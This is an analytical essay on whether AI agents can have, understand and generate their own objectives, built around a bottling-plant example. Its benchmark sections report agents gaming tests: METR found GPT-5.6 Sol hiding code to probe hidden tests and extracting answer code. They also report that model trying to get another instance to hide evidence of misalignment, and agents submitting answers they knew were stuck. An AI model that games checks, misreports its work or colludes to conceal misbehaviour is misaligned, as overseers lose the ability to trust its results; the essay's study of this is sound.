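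The argument from need also has a weakness, because bodily needs explain few of the objectives people have at work. Halving the stoppages meets none of the technician's bodily needs, and may deprive her of sleep. Leontiev's followers can reply that people also have cultural needs, such as the need to do a job well. But if people can learn needs, it is less clear why a preference that a machine has learned could never count. The distinction then depends entirely on the technician being alive.

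Some roboticists would rather give machines needs than argue about the definition. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* points out that engineers often define intelligence as achieving goals without asking whose goals they are, and proposes that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger already does a little of this, but if its battery runs flat, the owner can recharge it with no harm done, whereas a cat that starves cannot be revived. Jaeger's condition requires something closer to the cat. A robot that met it would have an interest in its own survival, but the company would still have to connect that interest with fewer stoppages.

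The argument from need is therefore most convincing as a reason to think that present machines lose nothing when they fail. A machine with nothing at stake can still hold on to a target, replan when something blocks it, and keep going after the manager has left, because these abilities depend on how it functions.

### Giving oneself the law

Immanuel Kant held that a will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law on which it acts. Reason must be able to accept that law for everybody, so a technician who set her target out of ambition would not count as autonomous. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, uses a looser definition, by which an agent is fully autonomous if it decides for itself what its goal or principle of action will be, such as devotion to knowledge or justice.

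Totschnig opposes a widespread argument that no rational machine could do this:

1. A rational agent judges every action by how well the action serves its present final goal, meaning the goal that it does not pursue for the sake of any other.
2. Replacing the final goal makes the agent less likely to achieve it.
3. So a rational agent never replaces its final goal.
4. An agent that never replaces its final goal does not give itself the law.
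5. Therefore a rational machine is not autonomous in this sense.

The reasoning about final goals comes from writers on AI risk, including the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose a machine's final goal is to produce as many bottles as possible, and it could switch to the goal of saving energy. It predicts that it will produce 10,000 bottles a day if it keeps its goal and 9,000 if it switches. It compares the options by the number of bottles produced, so it keeps its goal. The energy it would save by switching does not affect the choice, because saving energy is not yet its goal.

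Bostrom uses this reasoning to explain how a machine told to make paper clips might turn the whole universe into them. The same reasoning also offers hope, because a machine with a benevolent final goal would keep it. Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, an agent whose goals others can inspect might change them to become a more trustworthy partner, if that served its original goal better.

People seem to change their final goals. Totschnig gives the example of somebody who gives up a political cause to live for her family. Omohundro, Bostrom and others reply that evolution left people with a muddle of instincts and social influences, so they never had a truly final goal to replace. If this is right, the argument distinguishes agents with a single fixed goal from agents without one, rather than people from machines. A perfectly consistent human being would then be no more able to change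 final goals than the paper-clip machine.

The first premise also may not describe many machines. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, identifies it as a popular framing of AI, in which a rational agent always maximises its expected utility and people call this its goal. An agent built on a large language model usually receives its objective as written instructions. It has no programmed utility function that ranks every possible outcome, so its behaviour may be as muddled as a person's.

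Totschnig argues that even a machine with a clear final goal could come to change it. He claims that an agent understands its goal in terms of its other beliefs, so the goal depends on how the agent understands the world. For example, a machine built to make paper clips would at some point have to decide whether a bent wire is still a paper clip when no paper is left to clip. If it decided it was not, it would stop before it had used up the world.

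Totschnig thinks more precise instructions would not solve the problem. A technical definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, vacuum and the second, so it depends on physical theories that may turn out to be wrong. A modern chemist whose instructions mentioned phlogiston, a substance scientists once thought burning things released, would have to give up or guess what the writer would have wanted.

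This part of the argument is convincing about how an agent interprets a goal, but it does not establish that the agent can set its own. Suppose the manager orders the technician to keep the line safe, and the technician later learns that flour dust can explode. She will start cleaning places she used to ignore. Her understanding of the objective has changed, but she is still trying to do what the manager asked. Totschnig concedes that the goal stays the same in name, and that how far its meaning would drift is speculative. He calls the process full autonomy for practical purposes because nobody could predict where it would end. That unpredictability makes an agent harder to control, but it does not show that the agent has chosen its goal.

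Totschnig then makes a stronger claim, which he considers incontrovertible. A machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only because it promotes some value, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources (the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution, and its own will) and holds that, whichever is correct, we should expect the machine to change its original goal.

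The difficulty is that an agent could know a goal lacks justification and still keep it. A historian can explain why the members of a medieval guild thought a rule binding and feel no inclination to obey it. A machine might likewise understand everything people say about justification and go on making paper clips. To rule this out, Totschnig must also assume that recognising a value moves an agent to act on it, which many philosophers dispute. His case is weakest if values come from an agent's own will, because making paper clips may be what the machine wills.

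A regress also arises if a goal gets its force from a higher value, because that value then serves as the final goal, and Bostrom can ask why the machine would ever revise it. Totschnig answers that the machine would discover values instead of weighing them by its existing goal. That could happen in a machine that responds to reasons as a thoughtful adult does. He criticises his opponents for modelling future AI on today's programs, but his own general AI looks much like a reflective human being. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's paper, suspects that the debate is a search for the right human self-image to project onto future machines, and asks whether that is a meaningful aim.

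Totschnig shows that permanent goals do not follow from rationality alone. They follow if, in addition, what the machine learns cannot affect its goal. He has not shown that a machine with general intelligence would change its goal, so his conclusion that the fear of a paper-clip machine is "unfounded" goes too far. A machine that did change its goal might also choose one just as harmful.

### Agency as a matter of degree

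The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton ask how much agency a system has and of what kind, whereas the arguments so far treat an objective of one's own as something a machine either has or lacks. Their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities, each of which can be more or less developed.

| Capacity | What it consists of | Example in the bottling plant's AI agent |
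|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available actions | It holds a model of the line, built from sensor readings |
| Goal-directedness | Having or acquiring goals or values, and directing resources at them | It directs its diagnostic work at keeping the line running |
| Expectation | Assigning expected values to possible actions | It estimates the bottles lost by slowing down or running on |
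| Decision-making | Selecting and starting an action | It opens a work order |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time | It orders the part before it schedules the repair |
| Learning | Revising expectations when results differ from them | It trusts a sensor less after two false alarms |
| Autonomy | Using the other six more or less without outside control | It does all this overnight with nobody watching |

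A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of the capacities involved in agency. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle, but it cannot plan. Chai and Railton are willing to call both the larva and a robot vacuum cleaner agents, as long as people remember how little of each capacity the two have.

Chai and Railton say that people still specify most of the goals of present AI systems. An engineer, for example, gives a coding agent its task, and the agent is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. But they deny that this arrangement is part of agency itself, because humans and other natural agents also form and modify their end goals. Agents with fixed responses can manage with less thought in familiar situations, but they adapt poorly when circumstances change.

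This is a sound reply to the claim that agents as such can only serve goals from outside, but it does not show that a machine could set its own end goals. A system could score highly on all seven capacities and still pursue only what people had assigned to it, because the second capacity covers having goals as well as acquiring them. Chai and Railton stress that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found entirely new moves and improved as its developers removed human input. But the rules of each game still determined what counted as winning.

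Chai and Railton also discuss upbringing, which was a problem for the argument from origins. They note that from the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures resist adult requests that they think are harmful or unfair. A child learns many of her values from adults and can soon use them to object to an adult's instructions. Chai and Railton think that AI agents need something comparable, since an agent wholly under the control of a malicious user would not be safe. An agent that refused an order because it was harmful or unfair would be using a standard it had learned from people to reject an objective that people had given it.

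They warn that machines have no equivalent of the social dispositions that evolution gave human children, and they see little reason to think that present AI agents have conscious experience. But they say that AI agents can suffer setbacks in pursuing their goals, and that these work as punishments when a system learns. For Jaeger this would not be enough, because a system can learn from a setback without depending on success for its existence.

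### Present machines and possible ones

The argument from derived goals applies to every machine, because all machines originate with people, including any that other machines design. But the argument claims that a goal's origin decides whose goal it is. This is not true of people, and the argument gives no reason to treat machines differently. The narrower claim that machines only ever set sub-goals is about particular systems. It fits most present systems, as far as their makers' intentions go, but it could become false.

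The argument from need applies to any program that people can stop, copy and restart on hardware it does not maintain. This includes more intelligent models, so greater capability alone would not exempt them. The argument would not apply to a machine that had to produce and repair itself to go on existing, and Haselager would accept a weaker condition. To exclude every possible machine, a defender would have to claim that only biological life can maintain itself in the relevant way, which is a claim about chemistry and engineering as much as about agency.

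The argument from fixed final goals applies only to machines that evaluate everything by one unchanging measure. In 2020, Totschnig gave a different reason for denying that the machines of the day were fully autonomous. Each understood only a limited domain, and its model of the world stayed fixed while it operated. The first point is now much weaker, because a single language-model agent can discuss engineering, budgets and philosophy. The second still holds for many agents, whose underlying model does not change during use, although Chai and Railton describe methods that let a system adapt as it works.

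These arguments leave two differences between the technician and the plant's agent. People usually supply the agent's end goals, and the agent loses nothing if the stoppages continue. The company could rewrite the mandate to let the agent choose its own goals, provided it can produce an objective when given the choice, but no wording would give it something to lose from the stoppages. The arguments don't settle whether a machine must understand an objective to pursue it, or what present agents do when nobody gives them a task.

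## Does pursuing an objective require understanding it?

Some objectives take very little understanding to pursue. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without understanding anything. People expect more from a colleague. When a manager says somebody "understood the job", he may mean that she knew what would count as success, knew what the result was for, or noticed when the instruction stopped making sense.

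Suppose the plant manager tells the AI agent to keep unplanned stoppages on the filling line below four a week. To pursue this target, the agent has to represent the condition for success, which requires a definition of an unplanned stoppage and a way to count them. It can then work towards the target all year without any information about why stoppages matter to the company.

The company wants to avoid stoppages because they delay deliveries and because hurried restarts injure people. If two repairs would each prevent one stoppage, someone who knows this can choose the one that protects Friday's large order. She will also see that recording breakdowns as planned maintenance would meet the target without achieving anything the company wants.

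Then the plant loses its biggest customer, and the line starts filling bottles that nobody has ordered. Each time the agent prevents a stoppage, it now adds to the unsold stock. The instruction still has a clear condition for success, but meeting it no longer serves the instruction's purpose. A technician might know why the company wanted a reliable line and still not notice this mismatch, so noticing it is a separate ability from understanding the purpose. The law often requires some of this ability of people who work on instructions, since they have to interpret those instructions in light of their purpose.

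Pursuing an objective requires only knowing what counts as success. Setting one for somebody else is harder, because an objective is useful to a company only if whoever set it knew what the company wanted.

### Searle and Haugeland

Some philosophers deny that computers understand anything at all, however well they perform. The best-known argument is the Chinese Room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, and his answers are so good that Chinese speakers take him for one of them. Yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle's argument runs:

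1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Understanding requires a grasp of what the symbols mean.
3. Following rules about form is not enough to grasp meaning, as the man in the room shows.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this assumes what Searle has to prove, because the memorised system might understand Chinese even though the man does not.

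Other critics would connect Searle's Chinese room to the world with cameras and motors. Nothing connects the characters in the room to what they stand for, whereas the plant agent's symbol for vibration changes when the bearing shakes. Searle replied that the man in the room would receive the sensor readings as more symbols. But nerve impulses also reach the brain without labels, and to explain why brains understand anyway, Searle had to credit them with causal powers that he could not specify.

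Nobody could settle this dispute by inspecting the agent's work. Searle stipulated that the answers from the Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument gives no reason to expect worse maintenance from a machine. It challenges only the inference that an agent must have a mind because its work is good.

John Haugeland, another American philosopher, complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". His complaint resembles the argument that only living beings with needs have objectives, but it concerns understanding language. He argued that to follow an ordinary story, a reader has to understand what is at stake for the people in it, and that only someone with a life of her own to care about can do that. If he was right, indifferent machines should do badly at work that depends on this understanding.

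Today's language models are evidence against that prediction. They can explain why a character in a story is ashamed, or why a factory would want fewer stoppages, probably because they learned from a great deal of text by people who do care. But Haugeland later connected understanding with commitment to a standard. For example, a chess player who sees a rook move diagonally objects to the move rather than just noting the new position. This version of the claim does affect how work is done, because it concerns what a worker will refuse to accept as success. Researchers can test what a machine will refuse to accept without deciding whether it feels anything.

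### Do agents ask when something is missing?

An agent that knows what its work is for should often notice when an instruction leaves out something important. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and six others where the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input). With complete instructions, the agents finished the task within the rules in 76.5% of runs.

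| Missing from the instruction | Example | Asked a question | Finished the task | Kept to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The request names a file but not what to produce from it | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context | A sales report, with no word on which data source to trust | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Constraints | A scheduling task, without the ban on opening secret material | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

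Even when the instruction stated no goal, the agents asked in fewer than a third of runs. The low figure for following the rules needs careful interpretation, because Huang and colleagues scored the agents against rules that had been removed from the instructions. A new technician who borrows tools from a locker that nobody told her was private has not misunderstood her job. The 4.9% figure is more telling. A missing goal gets in the way of the work, whereas an agent can finish the job without noticing that a rule is missing.

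Whether an agent asks also depends partly on the harness, the software around the model. Agents in one of the four harnesses asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions, most of which an agent would discover only while working. One task, for example, was to count "quick" pit stops, with no definition of quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about these problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%.

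These falls make the models seem to have asked less often than they did, because a single unresolved problem failed the whole task. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four problems will resolve all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). In the database tasks, Claude resolved 61.2% of the problems and GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14.0%. Trinh and colleagues found that the GPT models mostly carried on with false beliefs and rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did detect it, and in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed under "alignment", it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

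Agents can ask too many questions as well as too few. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Developers can train agents to judge what to ask and when. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for each useful question and penalised it for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training it on databases also improved its questions about programming. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 83.95% of cases. The low rates elsewhere therefore probably reflect how developers have trained and tested agents more than a fixed limit on what such systems can notice.

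Sometimes an agent should object instead of asking. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks that were unsafe, contradictory or unsuitable in context. One task was to set aside 20,000 gigabytes of disk space as spare memory, which was impossible on the machine. On average, the models showed an intention to proceed in 80.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3%. These were 2025 models, but the pattern is what one would expect from systems that represent what counts as success but do not check whether it still makes sense.

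### Measuring goal-directedness

A model may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because it does not use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

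GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities.

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. To estimate R*, the researchers tested the model's measuring separately and simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model could reach 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

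Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues note that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly, which would compete with careful measuring.

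This measure doesn't show whether the model has any internal representation of its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for one in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model had to move step by step across a grid to a marked square. The researchers trained a separate program to locate the goal from the model's internal activity, and its estimates were, on average, less than two squares off. The program also recovered a rough map of the grid from this activity, and 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on that map. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from losing track of the goal.

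This is some evidence that a language model can represent its condition for success. Whether that representation affects the model's moves remains unproven, because changing the activity in a single layer of the network did not change them. Arghal and colleagues also put a key on a grid that had no door. Although the model could find the marked square almost every time, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually help in games.

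### Passing the test and defeating its purpose

Programmers check software with automated tests, and developers train coding models largely by rewarding them for passing such tests. The tests are a proxy for the actual purpose, working software. A model that passes them without achieving that purpose is "reward hacking". *EvilGenie* (2025) found this in all three commercial coding agents it examined, even on problems with unambiguous instructions. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), leading models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out, and some do so while recognising that they are in a test environment.

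*SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' pass rates on tests they can see and on hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, but an honest programmer would also produce a gap if their features worked separately but failed together.

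The effect is clearest in an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol from June 2026 by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

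p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in its standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

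| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting it as success pushed the estimate far beyond the longest tasks in the set, so the 270-hour figure is an extrapolation. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

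We cannot tell from the numbers alone why the model cheated. It may have taken passing the tests to be the whole objective and not understood that METR wanted to learn whether it could write the program. Or it may have represented that purpose well without that purpose influencing what it did. METR adds that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may come from how the testers set the tasks.

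Some evidence suggests that the model was not simply ignorant. METR saw it reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Hiding something makes sense only if somebody would object to it. But an agent can know that others would object without understanding the purpose of the task. A pupil who hides that he copied his homework knows that copying is forbidden, but he may still believe that the point of homework is to hand in correct answers.

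If the bottling plant's agent records breakdowns as planned maintenance because it has missed the purpose of the target, the manager can explain the purpose. If the agent knows the purpose and does it anyway, an explanation will not help, and the company needs either checks that the agent cannot game or a different model.

Experimenters can partly separate pursuing an objective from understanding it by changing what they tell the agent. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and runs each task with two prompts, one of which asks only for the best score and does not mention validity. If an agent still takes the shortcut after a clear explanation of why the result would be worthless, ignorance is probably not the reason. If the explanation stops it, the agent may have lacked the information, or it may have had the information but needed a reminder to act on it.

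Haugeland might say that a machine that can state the purpose but still accepts a worthless pass is like a chess player who lets the rook move diagonally. But *EvilGenie* found that reward hacking became rarer among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable, with the caveat that the hacking may have moved to harder problems. None of those models had a life of its own to care about. If the decline is real, a machine's willingness to hold out for a proper result varies with how its developers build and train it, and does not require it to have something to lose.

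### When the user does not know what is needed

These experiments all assume that somebody knows the purpose and could explain it. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, consider users who cannot explain it because they don't know what they are missing. Suppose that half the stoppages at the plant happen after deliveries from one glass supplier, and nobody has connected the two. The agent could ask the manager what counts as a stoppage, or which repairs come first, and he would answer correctly, but neither of them would be closer to the cause. To find it, somebody has to raise a question the manager has not thought of.

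Kaur and colleagues argue that most current systems, even those that act without a prompt, choose actions within a task whose goals and relevant factors someone has already fixed. A system can be uncertain about the factors it represents, but its uncertainty estimate leaves out all others. An agent that models only bearings and motors may be 95% confident that a motor will cause the next stoppage, because its model does not include glass as a possible cause.

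They propose limiting how strongly an agent commits itself according to how well it can claim to understand the situation. An action is a stronger commitment the more consequential it is and the harder it would be to undo. With little understanding, the agent should observe, ask or make small reversible changes, and it should be able to stop when new evidence contradicts its understanding. Reporting the pattern in the glass deliveries commits the company to nothing, whereas cancelling the supplier's contract could be a costly mistake if the real cause is the night shift that unloads the lorries.

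The paper presents an argument without experiments and leaves open how an agent could measure its own understanding. This gap is serious because a factor the agent has overlooked will not lower its confidence. It is safer for the agent to prefer reversible steps even when it is confident. The agent can slow the line for the next glass delivery and compare the stoppages. This would lose some bottles, but it might show the manager what he should have asked for.

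## How can a machine be built to generate its own goals?

A machine can get a new goal by picking one from a list, reacting to a surprise, looking for something to practise, or writing one in ordinary language. These methods leave different amounts to the machine, but all of them require a designer to supply something. Computer scientists use "goal" for any result a program works towards, including a sub-goal, the aim of a single task or an objective.

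### Adopting somebody else's goal

*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy works out for itself how to reach a goal, while one with motivational autonomy, or goal autonomy, has goals of its own.

A goal-autonomous agent can still work for other people, through what Castelfranchi calls goal adoption. It takes over another agent's goal because doing so serves one of its own. The bottling-plant technician gets the line ready for Friday's order because the manager wants it ready and she wants to keep her job. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, gives a formal definition:

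Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

In words, x has the goal p because x believes that y has it, and only for as long as x believes this. If the manager cancels the order, the technician no longer has a reason to get the line ready. In 1995 Castelfranchi described adoption as self-interested. By 2011 he allowed that it could occasionally be altruistic, so the technician might also help because she likes the manager.

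Such an agent needs some protection against influence, and Castelfranchi proposes a "double filter" that gives it control over both its beliefs and its goals. Promises and threats work only on goals. The manager can pay the technician to replace a sound bearing, but not to believe that it is worn. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), which draws on a book by Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, points out that one agent can lead another to adopt a goal that is not in its own interest. A salesman who persuades the technician that her bearings are unsafe can get her to order new ones without paying or instructing her.

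The designer of such a machine has to give it at least one goal that it does not adopt from anybody. Castelfranchi's 2011 list of where goals come from includes motives that engineers design and goals that somebody simply writes into a system. He does not count the written-in goals as adopted, because the system has no real choice. Suppose engineers give the plant's AI agent the motive of keeping the line running, and it accepts the manager's requests when they serve that motive. That agent adopts his goals, whereas one whose software copies every request straight into a job list does not. The manager might not notice the difference until he asks for something that would stop the line, which the first agent would not accept and the second would add to its list.

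### Choosing from a store of goals

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines a three-level hierarchy of objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object is anything with features and possible actions, such as a coffee cup. It becomes an agent when it serves a goal, so the cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee and an object again when nobody is using it. "Agent" here therefore includes many things that most people would call tools. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which it uses to generate its own goals.

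A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, whereas a motivation such as greed describes no particular state of affairs but can give somebody a reason to rob a bank. Luck and d'Inverno need motivations to end a regress, because if every agent took its goals from another agent, no goal would ever begin.

Luck and d'Inverno describe a robot in a car plant with three motivations: achievement, which means fixing tyres onto cars; hunger, which means keeping its power up; and self-preservation, which means avoiding breakdowns. The robot normally generates goals of attaching tyres, but it may replace them with the goal of recharging when its battery runs low, and it can decide to pause when it is about to overheat. They call it autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it. But somebody did decide that fitting tyres would count as achievement, so the robot chooses when to work and rest but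 not what the work is for.

That paper leaves open how a motivation produces a goal. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, give one answer. The agent has a store of known goals and a function that estimates how much a set of them would do for its motivations, given the goals it is already pursuing. It selects

G* = argmax effect(M, C, G)

where M is its motivations, C its current goals and G any set of goals from the store. It then adds G* to its current goals. Suppose the plant's agent has time for one job tonight and scores replacing a noisy bearing at 8 and cleaning the filters at 3. It takes on the bearing. It cannot choose a job that is missing from the store, however much that job matters.

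The same rule decides whether the agent helps anybody else. It accepts a request only if no goal in its store would serve its motivations better, so it would choose the bearing over a request that scores 5. An employer would have to bargain with such a machine or design its motivations so that the employer's requests nearly always score highest.

The designer therefore supplies the motivations, the store and the scoring function. In a later chapter, *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, Luck, d'Inverno and Steve Munroe describe the motivations as a fixed range that one can regard as innate, although their strengths vary. Hunger, for instance, grows until the agent feeds. They treat autonomy in this sense as absolute, so an agent either can generate its own goals or cannot. This puts a program that picks from fifty stored goals in the same class as one that can invent a goal nobody has listed.

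### Reacting to a surprise

Goal reasoning, also called goal-driven autonomy, lets a program change its goals when events differ from its predictions. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) presents ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), a program built for simulations with hostile opponents, hidden information and events outside its control. When ARTUE meets an obstacle, it can look for another way to reach the same goal, as an ordinary planner does, or switch to a different goal.

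The method has five steps. A goal-reasoning version of the plant's agent would apply them to a failing bearing as follows. The figures are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Predicts that at full speed the motor will vibrate at about 2 mm/s | A model of how the line normally behaves |
| Discrepancy | Measures 6 mm/s and registers the difference | A rule for how large a difference counts |
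| Explanation | Infers a worn bearing, because the temperature is rising too and a loose sensor would not cause that | Knowledge of faults and their signs |
| Formulating a goal | Adds the goal "bearing replaced" | A link from this kind of fault to this kind of goal |
| Choosing among goals | Puts the repair ahead of finishing today's order, because the bearing may not last until evening | Priorities or a way of calculating them |

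The agent then plans the repair as it would plan any other task. Without the explanation step, it would detect that something was wrong but have no basis for deciding what to do. It might replace the bearing when the only fault was a loose sensor. Molineaux and colleagues found that each of ARTUE's components was necessary to its performance.

A discrepancy is not always a problem. When the plant closes for its summer holiday, the motor's vibration falls to zero, far below the 2 mm/s in the model. An agent that formed a goal for every discrepancy would try to start the line. To avoid this, an agent has to judge whether a discrepancy matters to anything it is supposed to achieve, which requires goals it already has.

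The right-hand column of the table shows how much of the work people still do. Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha acknowledge in *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy* that such agents need a lot of knowledge about their field, including what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it. Their program, LGDA, learns this knowledge and stores it as cases. In the plant, an agent of this kind might learn that replacing the bearing ended the vibration last time and that tightening the sensor did not. It could then handle faults that no engineer had described in advance, but it would still need a measure of whether a response had worked. If that measure is the number of bottles filled, the agent will learn to form goals that increase that number.

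A good enough planner with one fixed objective might do the same things without any goal reasoning. If it maximised the number of bottles over the month and could foresee the breakdown, it would interrupt today's order to replace the bearing. Somebody watching the line could not tell the two programs apart. Goal reasoning is often a practical way to cope when the world is too complicated to plan for in full, and the new goals it produces are usually sub-goals of an objective that was there from the start.

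### Choosing what to practise

In reinforcement learning, a designer normally writes the reward function for one task. The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues wanted machines that would keep learning without being given new tasks, as infants do when they play. Cédric Colas, Oudeyer and others call an agent "autotelic" if it represents, generates and pursues its own goals. Such an agent chooses a goal, tries to reach it, checks whether it succeeded and improves its behaviour for that goal before choosing again.

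The difficulty is deciding which goal to try. An agent that looks for success will repeat what it can already do. If it looks for novelty or surprise, it may spend its time on noise, such as static on a television screen, which is always new and teaches it nothing. Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner proposed that a robot should go where it is learning fastest. In 2007 they tested the idea on a robot dog that they had placed on a baby's play mat, where it moved on to more complicated activities as it mastered simpler ones. They measured learning by how quickly the robot's predictions improved. For an agent that chooses goals, one can define learning progress as the recent change in its success rate:

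LP(g) = recent success rate for g − earlier success rate for g

Suppose an agent practises on a simulator of the filling line and has three goals. It picks a goal at random 20% of the time, so that it keeps testing goals that look hopeless. Otherwise, it picks each goal with a probability proportional to its learning progress on that goal.

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Chance of being chosen |
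|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fill level steady | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 7% |
| Restart after a jam without spilling | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 87% |
| Fill bottles with the pump switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

Each goal gets a third of the random choices, or about 0.067. The second goal also gets the remaining 0.8, for a total of about 0.87, because it is the only one on which the agent is improving. The agent rarely chooses the first goal because it has mastered it, or the third because it is impossible, although nobody has told it either fact.

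In some experiments, Colas and colleagues used the absolute value of learning progress, so that an agent would also return to a skill it was losing. If its success at keeping the fill level steady fell from 0.95 to 0.75, that goal would score the same as restarting after a jam, and the agent would choose each about 47% of the time.

In the simplest systems of this kind, people write the list of goals. In another experiment, Colas and colleagues let the agent make up its own. A simulated partner described in simple sentences what the agent had just done. The agent used these sentences to learn to recognise when it had achieved a goal, then recombined parts of them into goals the partner had never described. This leaves more to the machine than a list written by people does, but the researchers still supplied the sentences, the method of recombining them and the agent's world.

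They also supplied the standard by which it chose, and learning progress is a poor standard for most paid work. Once the agent could restart the line without spilling in 95% of attempts, it would stop choosing that task, just when the company would want to put it to work. The method selects goals that are worth learning, which suits an agent preparing for tasks it does not yet know, but a work objective has to be worth achieving even when the work teaches nothing.

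### Proposing tasks in words

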